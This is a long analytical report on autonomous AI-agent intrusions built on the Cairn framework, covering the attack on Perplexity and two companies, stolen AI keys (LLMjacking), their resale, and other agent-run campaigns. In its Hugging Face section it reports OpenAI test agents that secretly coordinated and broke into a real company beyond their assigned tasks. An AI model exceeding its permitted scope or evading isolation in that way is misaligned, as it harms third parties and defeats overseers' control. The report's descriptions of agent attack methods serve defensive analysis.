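Besides the agents' notes, the server held material that the agents had extracted. A configuration file copied from a company's server is far better evidence than a sentence claiming access to that server, and the company could recognize its own file at once. Faisal and ThreatRoundup don't separate the findings that rest on copied material from those that rest on an agent's summary. That information would probably show how serious the breaches were better than anything else Perplexity has.

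Perplexity reportedly did not test the credentials it recovered, so it can't vouch that any particular key worked. Its decision was understandable, because using another company's stolen key without permission may be illegal and would have left Perplexity's activity in the victim's logs next to the attacker's. Truffle Security does test leaked keys, thousands at a time, but it collects them from public places and not from a break-in that is still going on. The agents had apparently tried the keys themselves, so the logs may contain some of AWS's replies.

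Some of the records were also reportedly incomplete. This makes it harder to check the successes the agents claimed, but it also means the breaches may have been larger than the surviving notes suggest, even though most of the caution in the coverage is about exaggeration.

### From "possible" to "compromised"

Several articles are more certain at the top than further down. The Hacker News has "Reportedly Breaches" in its headline, but its description for search engines and social media says without qualification that related attacks "obtained cloud credentials at two other companies". ThreatRoundup's opening says the server "showed" that the attacker had breached both companies, but its later paragraph on the victims uses "reportedly" for each break-in and includes Perplexity's warning about the agents' logs.

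Faisal's short article describes the breaches with three different degrees of certainty. In the introduction, the attacker "appears to have breached" the companies, and a paragraph later it "had already breached" them. The most accurate wording comes further down, where Faisal writes of "evidence suggesting" that they had suffered breaches.

In a heading, Le Monde Informatique calls the two companies "ciblées" (targeted), which would be correct even if every attempt to break in had failed. Markovic's headline uses "compromised" without qualification, so someone who reads only the headline will believe more than Perplexity claimed.

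### Which claims hold up?

There is good evidence that someone tried to attack the two companies. The scripts and workspaces aimed at them are direct evidence of this, whether or not the attacks worked. The operator could have planted the files to mislead investigators, but there is no sign of this, and Perplexity's own logs link the server to a real attack. The account of the warnings on 4 November comes from Perplexity alone, but it is also fairly safe to accept, because the two companies would know if they had never received them.

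The agents probably got into at least one system connected with each company and took some credentials. The accounts give specific ways in, both of them ordinary weaknesses that an agent could find without unusual skill. The evidence is strongest for the token at Company A, because Perplexity describes it as "live" and the agent would have needed a working credential to take over the workspace. The evidence is weaker for the credentials reportedly taken at Company B, because they came from a demo system where some of the passwords may have been fake. Neither campaign had reached the two models, probably, by the time Perplexity last read the files.

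The full extent of the damage is unknown because the public accounts don't establish whether the stolen AWS keys worked, what they gave access to, or whether the operator still has a way into Company B. The two companies could answer most of these questions from their own AWS logs if they had the right logging turned on in the autumn.

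## Why would an attacker want someone else's access to AI models?

At all three companies, the agents tried to get credentials that could run two top AI models through Amazon Bedrock. Press accounts don't name the models, and nobody has publicly established what the operator planned to do with them. Other thieves have stolen AI access to avoid paying for it, to resell it, or to run further attacks, and any of these motives would fit this case.

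Cairn needs a model to run, so the operator must already have had one. The operator probably stole access to get something that model didn't offer, such as greater ability, lower costs, more capacity or a better way to hide.

Stolen AWS access has other uses. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a June 2026 intrusion into an AWS machine that appeared to pass requests to AI models. The intruder used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. None of the accounts of the attack mentions anything similar at Companies A and B, which is weak evidence that the operator wanted access to the models.

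### From stolen keys to a resale market

Security researchers call the use of stolen credentials to run AI models "LLMjacking", from "large language model" and "hijacking". The cloud security company Sysdig introduced the name in May 2024, after attackers stole cloud credentials and tried them on ten AI services, including Bedrock. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if the thief used as much as the account allowed.

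Attackers were already reselling other people's access in 2024. That year, a sex-chat service ran on Permiso's leaked test key and sold its customers AI use that Permiso was paying for. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of collecting exposed customer keys for its Azure OpenAI service and selling the access to others. According to Microsoft, the group also supplied instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities, so its buyers were getting a service that they couldn't have bought legitimately.

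By October 2026, established middlemen were buying stolen access to AI models. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, a post for the security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) write that these "LLM brokers" have made stolen access easy to turn into money. A thief who can sell to a broker doesn't need to find customers or have any use for a model, so more people have a reason to steal keys.

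Resale is well documented in other cases, but it's only plausible in the Perplexity case. The published descriptions of the attacker's server don't mention a broker, a price list or any customers.

### "Black October"

The attack on Perplexity began near the end of October 2026, a bad month for AI developer platforms, which are services where programmers build and run software that uses AI. Read and McCarthy count at least nine that disclosed security incidents that month, including Fireworks AI, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway and Warp. Another of the nine, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its incident.

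These platforms are attractive because they store their customers' keys. A customer's program needs its keys whenever it runs, so the customer usually saves them on the platform as "environment variables", settings that the program reads when it starts. One break-in can expose the keys of thousands of customers. A gateway, which passes a company's requests to several AI providers, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* says that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can hold keys for every provider it connects to.

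The intruders got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, OpenCode blamed an old system, and Warp blamed an outside supplier. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw linking the incidents. They connect the incidents mainly because the intruders were looking for stored keys, especially those for AI services, and because Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of AI agents.

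This is good evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show that one group was responsible. A month later, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counted another twenty related incidents and warned against treating all activity involving one popular attack framework as a single campaign. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also describes attackers collecting AI access tokens for LLMjacking. No public evidence ties Perplexity's attacker to any of these break-ins, although the timing and what was stolen are similar.

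Wiz also tracked two company keys that it traced to one of the platform breaches. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep of keys from several organizations. A request for Claude Fable 5.1, a top Anthropic model, failed, but a second request, for Claude Opus 5.5, worked. For the next few days the keys were used only lightly, apparently by a program checking that they were still valid.

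Four days after the first test, someone used one of the keys to try models from many developers, and all of them worked except Fable. Heavy use began within hours. Over the next 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests through Bedrock, or more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Opus models. The requests ended when the key stopped working for the thief.

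No single person could read 720,000 answers in 30 hours, so the traffic must have come from many users or from automated software. That fits resale, but it also fits a large group of agents. Testing one model after another looks like a seller checking which models are available to sell, though a careful user might do the same.

The failed requests for Fable may help explain why Perplexity's attacker targeted more than one company. The operator wanted two particular models, and a stolen AWS key may not give access to them even if it gives access to many others.

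### Using stolen models for more attacks

An agent framework may send its model a huge number of requests during one attack. Criminals who pay for those requests face a growing bill and risk losing the account if the provider notices what they are doing. Using stolen access reduces both problems.

Amazon has published some of the best evidence that attackers use AI this way. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, its decoy servers received requests from agents running on ARTEX, another AI penetration-testing framework. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, writes that these requests included the agents' operating memory from real campaigns. An agent normally sends this memory to its own model so that the model can choose the next step. The attackers had probably connected their agents to the decoys because they thought the decoys were unprotected AI services.

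According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the agents also looked for the keys that AI applications use to reach model providers. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"), describes the resulting cycle, in which attackers steal keys to AI models and use them to power their own agents, which can then look for more keys.

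Decoys can show what attackers try, but not how many real companies lost keys. Attackers also used ARTEX for more than stealing keys. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that Amazon also saw it in campaigns against cryptocurrency exchanges.

Attackers have run their tools on someone else's AI in other cases too. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes a request sent in March 2026 to a server running Ollama, software for hosting AI models. The request, about 140,000 characters long, contained the full instructions for an automated penetration-testing agent, which the sender had aimed at a third party's live website. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

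This motive fits the operator's known behaviour best, because they were already attacking companies with AI agents and had an obvious use for better models that someone else would pay for. But they could also have sold any spare capacity. The reported goal covers only getting the credentials, not how they would be used.

### Avoiding bans and staying hidden

Some people can't open an account with the developer of the model they want. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, for example, and developers close the accounts of customers who break their rules. A key stolen from a company in good standing can get around both obstacles. In September 2024, Sysdig described a Russian user reaching a Claude model on Bedrock with stolen AWS credentials.

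This motive is plausible in the Perplexity case, but neither the operator's location nor any history of bans is public. Even if the operator lived somewhere without access, the two models might have been meant for customers elsewhere.

Another possible reason is secrecy. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* argues that stolen access is "a great way to avoid detection" for anyone who wants to use a language model maliciously. The requests appear under the victim's name, and the victim's ordinary traffic may help to hide them. This makes sense, but it doesn't show why a particular thief wanted the access. Heavy use is also harder to hide. A few hundred extra requests might go unnoticed in a large company's account, but 800,000 in 30 hours probably won't.

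### Copying a model's abilities

Several of the platforms attacked in October suspected another motive, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation takes a great many answers, and leading developers forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. Stolen keys could save someone who does it anyway a lot of money, and would also make them harder to identify and ban.

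Read and McCarthy note that OpenCode and CommandCode both attributed their incidents to attempts at distillation. Railway's first report on its breach also raised the possibility, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026). These are suspicions more than findings, because a platform can often tell that someone took its customers' keys but usually can't see what the thief did with the models' answers. Wiz's flood of 800,000 requests would suit distillation about as well as resale.

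The Perplexity attacker's focus on two top models is compatible with distillation, since the best models produce the best training data for other models. But they are also the models that buyers want most and that make the most capable attack agents, so the focus doesn't narrow down the attacker's motive very much.

### What is stolen access worth?

Railway, which hosts software for other companies, has given the clearest figure for the losses. An intruder broke into its systems on 20 October 2026, and its engineers noticed about six and a half hours later. Railway's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the intruder decrypted stored settings from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. The thieves then ran up $740,000 in fraudulent charges on customers' AI keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent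 AI Charges* (2026).

We can use this figure to estimate what a reseller might earn. Assume that the $740,000 reflects the providers' normal prices, that the thieves resold all of the access, and that buyers paid 30% of the normal price. The discount is invented for the example, and it isn't publicly known how much of the access anyone resold. The results would be:

- **Sellers receive:** 0.30 × $740,000 = $222,000
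- **Buyers save:** $740,000 − $222,000 = $518,000
- **Victims, or whoever refunds them, lose:** $740,000

A reseller who paid normal prices and offered the same discount would lose $518,000. The thieves could keep the $222,000, minus the cost of the break-in and any broker's cut. If they resold only a tenth of the access, they would receive $22,200. If they used all of it for their own agents, they would avoid a bill of $740,000, although they might have used less if they'd had to pay.

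The average loss is only $7.40 for each of the 100,000 workspaces, but that average is misleading because 100,000 is a maximum and many of the workspaces may have held no AI keys. Users affected by the OpenCode breach reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. If the typical loss at Railway was $1,000, 740 customers would account for the whole sum. A thief may therefore have to steal a large number of settings to find a few hundred valuable keys.

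### Who pays, and who can notice?

The owner of a stolen key gets the bill first, but who finally pays depends on the companies involved. *Railway pagará 740.000 dólares por claves de IA robadas* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Railway will pay for the fraudulent use and that refunds differ from one AI provider to another. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. A gateway may owe money to the developers whose models the thief used, which would make a refund expensive.

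In a different series of thefts, attackers took AWS credentials from customers' compromised applications. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft of AWS credentials* quotes Amazon as saying that its services "were not compromised and operated as designed". That is accurate, since the services are designed to accept a valid key, but the statement didn't address who should pay for what the thieves used.

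The model's developer may have trouble noticing the theft. Anyone who signs up with a developer directly has to give payment details, and the developer can check their location and any earlier bans. On Bedrock, the customer's account is with AWS. A request made with a stolen key appears to come from a real, paying customer with permission to use the model, so the developer may see nothing wrong. It may not even see the customer's name or the text of the requests. The coverage leaves unclear how much AWS shares with developers about the newest models.

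AWS and the key's owner have a better chance of spotting misuse, because they can compare new requests with the account's past behaviour and look for unfamiliar locations, models the company has never used, or a sudden jump in spending. For both keys that Wiz followed, the first unauthorized request came from a home internet address, whereas the heavy earlier use had come from the breached platform's servers. On one key, this early sign appeared four days before the flood of requests began.

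## What is Cairn, and how much did it do without a person?

Cairn is an open-source agent framework that appeared on GitHub around April 2026. Its user supplies a starting point and a goal, and the agents work out the steps in between, using a shared record of what they have found. In the campaigns that Perplexity uncovered, the agents apparently chose most of those steps. But a person set the goal, ran the servers and probably picked the companies, so the attack was not fully autonomous, although Faisal says Perplexity considers it one of the earliest known attacks by a fully autonomous agent on a large technology company.

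### Where Cairn came from

A GitHub account named oritera publishes Cairn. The project's introduction, oritera's *Cairn*, invites businesses to "contact me" about a commercial license, so one person may hold the rights. A third-party listing, ara.so's *Cairn AI Automated Penetration Testing System* (2026), credits a team called Bytex. Both could be right if oritera belongs to Bytex, but ara.so has no stated connection to the project and is a weak source.

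Cairn was released around late April 2026. In late May, SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera* listed the project as one month old with 1,212 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. By August, about four months after the release, attackers were running Cairn against real organizations, according to Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*.

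Amazon called Cairn a research and problem-solving engine for defenders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). Its developer, oritera, describes it more broadly as "a general-purpose problem-solving engine" and presents penetration testing as the first field in which it has proved effective. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, a study of Cairn control panels that their owners had left open to the internet, agrees that the design is generic. Eyal Sela, a researcher at the security company Gambit Security, also agrees, and Greig quotes him as saying that Cairn "has no internal structuring for cybersecurity". Sela thinks this makes Cairn more significant than ARTEX, because a tool with less built-in structure is harder to predict.

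The design may be general, but the only results that oritera presents are from security testing, in a penetration-testing contest that Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, ran for AI systems. Cairn was the only one of 610 entries to solve all 54 problems. It finished third, so the final ranking must have depended on something besides the number of problems solved, perhaps speed. ara.so lists it in fourth place "online", which may refer to a different stage of the contest.

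The developer also writes that the complete system ran for the first time at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest, with no special training and no tools made for the field. If that's right, most of the skill came from the language model, and Cairn mainly kept the work organized. The score is weak evidence of how Cairn would do against a well-defended company, because organizers of such contests normally plant flaws so that every problem has a solution. Perplexity may have had no flaw that the agents could find.

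oritera tells users to run Cairn only where they have explicit permission, and disclaims responsibility for misuse. Such a notice has no technical effect on what the program does.

### How the agents share their work

Cairn treats a break-in as a search for a path. Its agents have a starting point, which may be only a company's web address, and a goal, and they must find a route between them. oritera argues that mathematical proofs and the search for unknown software flaws have the same form.

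In Cairn, the starting point is called the "origin". A "fact" is a finding an agent has written in the shared record. An "intent" is an agent's proposal to look into something that no agent has looked into yet. People can add "hints" to the record at any time.

Suppose several people are trying to find out why a washing machine won't drain. They know at the start that the program has finished and the drum is still full of water. This is the origin, and the goal is to find the cause. They pin a sheet of paper to the wall and agree to communicate only by writing on it.

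One of them reads the sheet and proposes checking whether the drain hose has a kink and whether the pump runs. These are intents. Somebody takes the first, looks behind the machine and writes that the hose is straight. Somebody else takes the second and writes that the pump hums but no water moves. Both findings are now facts. A third person reads them, suspects something is stuck in the pump, and adds an intent to open it. Whoever takes that intent finds a coin. The next person to read the sheet decides the group has reached the goal, and everyone stops.

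At the start, nobody planned to open the pump. The first two results led to that task, and Cairn's agents can arrive at steps their operator never listed in the same way. The machine's owner could also have written on the sheet, halfway through, that there had been coins in a pocket. With that hint, someone would still have opened the pump and found the coin, but it would be wrong to say that they had worked it out alone.

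Cairn's agents do much the same. At the start, one of them tries to solve the whole problem directly. After that, in some tasks an agent reads the record, judges whether the agents have reached the goal, and proposes what to try next. In other tasks, an agent carries out one intent and reports one fact. No agent has a fixed job such as "scanner" or "team leader", and the agents don't send each other messages.

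This arrangement suits long jobs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it may lose track of something it learned hours earlier. An agent in Cairn doesn't have to remember, because it can read the record before it starts. If one agent crashes or wastes an hour, the others carry on. Computer scientists call this arrangement a blackboard, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used one for speech recognition in the 1970s. In Cairn, a language model reads the board and writes the tasks, so programmers don't have to decide the possible kinds of task beforehand.

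Mistakes can also spread through the record, such as the possibly exaggerated claims about Companies A and B. An agent judges whether the goal has been reached, so a run can end when the agent wrongly decides that it has. According to Zorz, a run otherwise ends when no options are left or the operator stops it.

### 276 tasks in 19.5 hours

Markovic gives detailed figures for one of the three campaigns that Perplexity found, but identifies it only as "one campaign". One worker came up with 276 follow-up tasks by itself over 19.5 hours, and up to 14 of them ran at once. These tasks reportedly belong to the campaign against Company A, where the agents found an old token that still worked. The headline of ThreatRoundup's digest, "One Prompt, 276 Tasks: The AI Attacker That Went After Perplexity", gives the impression that Perplexity was the target of these tasks.

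A new task appeared every 4.2 minutes on average (19.5 × 60 ÷ 276). A human tester might keep up that pace for an hour or two, but hardly for 19.5 hours. If 14 tasks had been running at every moment, the total working time would have been 273 hours (14 × 19.5), or about 59 minutes per task. Since 14 was the peak, the average task was probably much shorter, assuming that all 276 ran.

The "single worker" running 14 tasks at once in Markovic's account was probably the closed-off environment that Cairn sets up for each campaign, with several agents inside it. Each agent in Cairn takes only one intent at a time, but several can share an environment.

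The count of 276 tasks is better evidence of how long the agents could work without a person than of their skill. An operator could set a goal in the evening and find the next day that the agents had drawn up a long list of tasks and worked through much of it. But one task might be to read a single file, and some may have repeated others. At Company A, the search that found the token may have mattered more than nearly everything else on the list.

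### Going back to dead ends

The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but 19 of them (51%) were pursued again in later tasks. The 37 may come from more than one campaign, so dividing them by the 276 tasks wouldn't give a failure rate.

Reusing failures can help because a failed attempt often reveals something. The straight hose behind the washing machine didn't explain the fault, but it made a problem in the pump more likely. Similarly, a server's refusal may reveal that a feature exists but is open only to certain users. An agent can return to the refusal hours later, when another agent has found something that changes how the refusal should be interpreted. A company that has blocked an attempt may therefore see the agents try to reach the same feature another way.

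Returning to a failure can also waste time. Some agents can't tell a promising failure from a hopeless one, and an agent that keeps retrying a hopeless attack would also have a high rate of reuse. In the Cairn campaign that Amazon studied, one unsuccessful operation went on for about 16 hours and 148 actions, according to Bot Mutiny. Markovic doesn't report whether any of the 19 second attempts produced a new finding or a break-in. So although the 51% is evidence that the agents used their record of failures, we can't tell from it whether they used that record well.

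### What did the operator decide?

Calling an attack autonomous or not hides the fact that different people and programs made different decisions. For the three campaigns that Perplexity found, the division was probably something like this:

| Decision or job | Who did it | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The operator | Cairn needs a goal to start, and all three campaigns had the same one |
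| Choosing the companies | Probably the operator | Cairn also needs a starting point, though other software can supply it |
| Setting up servers, Cairn and a model | The operator | The agents couldn't run without them |
| Getting accounts and proxies | Probably the operator, perhaps with help from the agents | The press accounts disagree |
| Starting and restarting runs | Unclear | No account covers this |
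| Choosing what to probe and how | Mostly the agents | Perplexity's description of the files on the attacker's server |
| Creating follow-up tasks and dropping or reviving them | The agents | The same files |

It is hard to tell whether the operator or the agents set up the accounts and proxies, because Markovic and Faisal disagree about who created the accounts. The agents had a web browser, so they could have filled in the sign-up forms. Proxy services normally charge, and about 290 proxy addresses would have been easier for a person to arrange in advance. Quite possibly, the operator supplied the proxies and email addresses, and the agents used them as needed.

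Nobody has explained who started the runs. The activity at Perplexity lasted fifteen days, with a quiet spell before the big scan on 2 November. The Cairn operations that Zorz describes took from 20 minutes to just over 50 hours. If the runs at Perplexity were of similar length, there must have been several, and a person or a scheduling program had to start each one. The agents might have decided to change pace on 2 November, but it might equally have been a new run with new instructions.

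### How much help did other operators give?

There are better records of what other operators of Cairn did themselves. Amazon found a Cairn server that had no password, so its analysts could read the operator's instructions and the agents' output. The operator had given the agents a list of network addresses at East Asian universities and variations on a one-line goal. Greig reports that, according to Amazon's CJ Moses, the agents then planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step".

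This is good evidence, because Amazon could compare what the operator had typed with what the agents did, but it doesn't rule out that the operator chose some of the steps. The agents found their own way into one university, but Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* reports that the operator then pointed them at a second university's network.

Sometimes the operator has already done part of the work. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers 25 Cairn operations, probably by one person or a small team. Zorz writes that the attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. But one task, against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, included information somebody had gathered beforehand: the addresses of the company's remote-access systems, the names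 of user groups and their shared passwords.

An agent that starts with passwords has far less to discover than one that starts with a web address, but the two would look equally autonomous if we counted only the steps they took after the start. The same attackers also appear to have switched to a stronger model when they retried targets that a weaker one had failed to breach. That choice also affected the outcome, but a count of the agents' steps would not include it.

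Hints are a third way for people to help. Snorre explains that an operator can post one on the shared board at any time, and every agent can then use it. A one-sentence hint at the right moment could redirect a campaign that had been stuck for hours. Cairn's designers evidently expected people to step in sometimes, since they made hints one of the three kinds of entry in the record.

Amazon's remark is consistent with the findings about preloaded intelligence and hints, because an operator can leave every next step to the agents and still give them most of what they need to know. The remark is evidence that the agents made the decisions during most of a run, but it doesn't show that they could have done as well without help.

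Automation can also take over some of the operator's usual work. Snorre found a group of 14 panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, that seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking attackers. Software appeared to supply many of the tasks. One typical task included a list of shopping websites and a note that software had already checked that each site accepted orders. In a system like this, a person chooses the type of victim and may never look at the individual names.

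In an earlier campaign that Unit 42 described in 2026, the attacker directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked for targets and their weaknesses, fetched tools and started attacks by itself, but the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work. The agent had a lot of freedom but apparently achieved less with it than the agents in the Cairn campaigns.

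It's unclear how much help the agents got at Perplexity, Company A and Company B. The press accounts don't mention any hints or preloaded information, but journalists working from Perplexity's report could only repeat what the company had chosen to include. Cairn keeps hints in the same record as facts, so the files on the attacker's server may show whether the operator gave any, though some of the records were reportedly incomplete. A list of the operator's hints and when they were added would be a better guide to the agents' autonomy than the number 276. If the operator added none in 19.5 hours, the agents ran the Company A campaign by themselves once it had begun. If a hint told them where to look for the token, they were much less autonomous.

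### The contrast with Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a different kind of autonomy, because nobody had asked for it, whereas the agents that attacked Perplexity were doing what their operator wanted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on set exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

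### Which model was behind the attack?

No published account names the model that the agents used against Perplexity. Their use of Cairn doesn't identify it, because Cairn works with coding agents from more than one company, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 25 operations in Unit 42's study all used models from Chinese developers. Thirteen ran on Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and twelve on two versions of DeepSeek V4. That was a different campaign, and there is no public evidence that the same people attacked Perplexity.

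Knowing the model's name would help in judging what the attack shows about AI. If a cheap and fairly weak model got into Companies A and B, many more people could do the same. Failure at Perplexity would be better evidence for the company's defences if the model was a top one. The name might also help to identify the operator. If the agents called a model over the internet, its provider may have payment details and a record of the requests, unless the operator was already using a stolen key. If the operator ran a downloaded model on their own machines, no provider would have those records.

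## What have other attacks with such tools achieved?

In the second half of 2026, attackers used Cairn and similar tools against far more organizations than the three in the Perplexity case. In one campaign they took at least 600,000 payment card records from online shops, and in another they broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, as they reportedly did at Companies A and B, but in at least one attack they found a flaw that nobody had reported before. Much of the evidence comes from servers that the attackers failed to protect. It gives a good idea of what the agents can do, but is a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen.

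### Attacks on online shops

The security company Gambit Security recovered a server from which an operator was attacking hundreds of online retailers. Sela (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that the operator launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The activity began in July and was still going on when Sela published the findings on 22 September.

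The 600,000 card records came from only two companies. The operator also put skimmers on five websites. Skimmers are scripts that copy card details as customers enter them. The agents got some access to a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major US airline.

In some of the breaches the agents also destroyed data, because the operator's instructions included clean-up procedures that deleted more than the intruder's traces. The operator probably never intended this damage, since a thief who wants card numbers has little reason to draw attention by wiping a shop's files.

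Gambit's evidence is better than what Perplexity has on Companies A and B. The server held stolen data, and Sela's team could see some of the skimmers on the shops' live websites. For other breaches, Sela relied on the agents' logs and claims, arguing that the claims the team could check had turned out to be accurate. This is reasonable, but the checkable claims may not be typical, because a skimmer on a public web page is easier to verify than access to an internal system. Somebody had also deleted 57 of the 105 projects before Gambit could study them, so there may have been more victims.

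The $25 in the title is the average cost of a scan, whether or not it led to a break-in. The operator's own cost review gives an average of $25.46 over 101 completed scans. If the 105 projects cost the same on average and each had a different target, the 27 known successes cost about $99 each (105 × $25.46 ÷ 27). That covers only the use of AI models, not servers or the operator's time, but it's still very little for a break-in.

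The operator managed the campaign through Hermes, another open-source AI agent, and typed 1,951 instructions in 260 sessions. Most were short orders to start an attack or to take the next step after getting in. Sela describes the campaign as almost entirely unattended, but that fits the long Cairn runs better than the campaign as a whole, because the operator was still deciding what to do with the successful break-ins.

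Gambit's report prompted another security company, NorForge, to search for Cairn control panels that anyone could open. It found more than 20 that were probably malicious. The busiest group was Chinese-speaking, had 14 panels and over 1,100 projects, and mostly targeted shops, like the attacker Gambit found. Snorre thinks the group wanted lasting access to payment systems so it could make money from them later. It may be the same attacker, so adding the two sets of victims together could count some twice.

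Press reports disagree about the number of victims, but the best figure for companies breached is "more than 100". *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) has that figure in its headline, while its summary for search engines says that the operations "hit hundreds of organizations". One figure probably counts break-ins and the other attempts. *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a single operator tried more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September, and breached sites belonging to over 100 companies. Roughly one attempt in twelve therefore succeeded. NorForge's figure of 1,100 is for projects on the panels, not victims.

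Some of these breaches may have been limited. EconoTimes reports that the appliance maker SharkNinja contained an intrusion at a separate product-support site, and that the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier-run site. The farm machinery maker Deere had taken remedial steps and found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Reuters could not determine whether the attackers took any data in the main campaign. NorForge itself confirmed one claimed intrusion, at a hardware parts vendor.

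Snorre estimates that the AI models cost about $5,000 overall, or $50 for each successful intrusion. The panels didn't show how much the agents had used the models, so nobody can check the estimate against actual usage.

### Attacks that look like espionage

The 25 Cairn operations in Unit 42's study targeted at least 19 organizations. Seven belonged to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defense or defense policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. According to Zorz, the attackers gained unauthorized access or took data at 10 of the 19. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the operations collected intelligence for China.

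That is just over half, compared with one in twelve for the shops, but the two rates measure different things. Unit 42 counted any unauthorized access or data theft, and the attackers it studied sometimes retried a difficult target with a better model. The number of targets is also a minimum, because the researchers could not link every operation to a specific target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

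Some of the ten intrusions were serious. At a standards body, the agents obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a live ballot document. They could also have controlled voting functions there by logging in as other customers. At a semiconductor company, they created new administrator accounts. A website connected with a defense-policy program exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government email addresses.

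The largest figure is for a US teachers' union. Unit 42 writes that "the framework logged access to more than one million member records". Cairn recorded access, but the agents may have been able to open the records without copying all of them.

Amazon's investigation of attacks on East Asian universities documents the failures in detail. Amazon's analysts found the attacker's open Cairn server on 10 September 2026, two days after the campaign began. The activity lasted about 48 hours. Amazon attributes it with moderate confidence to a China-linked group, because the instructions were in Simplified Chinese, the clock was set to Chinese time, and the universities were likely to interest China.

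The agents spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database server. The server accepted connections without a login, but the agents never managed to take control of it, writes Zeljka Zorz (2026) in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and other public pages. They tried over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords in more than six hours, and none worked.

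The agents succeeded against MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical images with the help of AI. They examined how the program worked, tested its upload feature and found that it let them write files where they shouldn't have been able to. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that they wrote the first files to the server about 11 minutes after they began examining the program. In a later session they took full control of the server.

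The headline figure of 11 minutes excludes about 22 hours of failed work on other systems. The agents could lose that much time without giving up their advantage, since whoever ran the medical program would still have had only 11 minutes to react.

According to Bot Mutiny, the operator had given the agents a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and Amazon inferred that the operator had probably opened that route with the same new flaw. Greig reports this use of the flaw as fact. The first break-in is better documented because Amazon could follow it step by step in the agents' output.

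Google has also seen intruders use Cairn, at companies in the US aerospace sector. Greig doesn't say how many companies were affected or what the intruders took, so the finding mainly shows that another group of investigators has come across the tool.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a framework similar to Cairn. The FBI warned in November 2026 that it could turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool and "automate multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed". Greig lists ARTEX attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. Microsoft linked ARTEX to Chinese state-backed attackers who had targeted ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers.

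Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) describes ARTEX as one of several frameworks attackers were using for "highly-automated intrusions". In September, the group had said the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. This suggests that attackers adopted agents quickly, though some of the apparent change may be due to investigators having learned what to look for.

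### More attacks, or better ones?

Unit 42 concluded from its 25 operations that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The agents got in through weak passwords, faulty permission checks and old flaws the victims hadn't fixed. If that's right, the usual defenses still work, and organizations mainly need to apply them more thoroughly. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also from Unit 42, similarly found that attackers' agents used standard tools.

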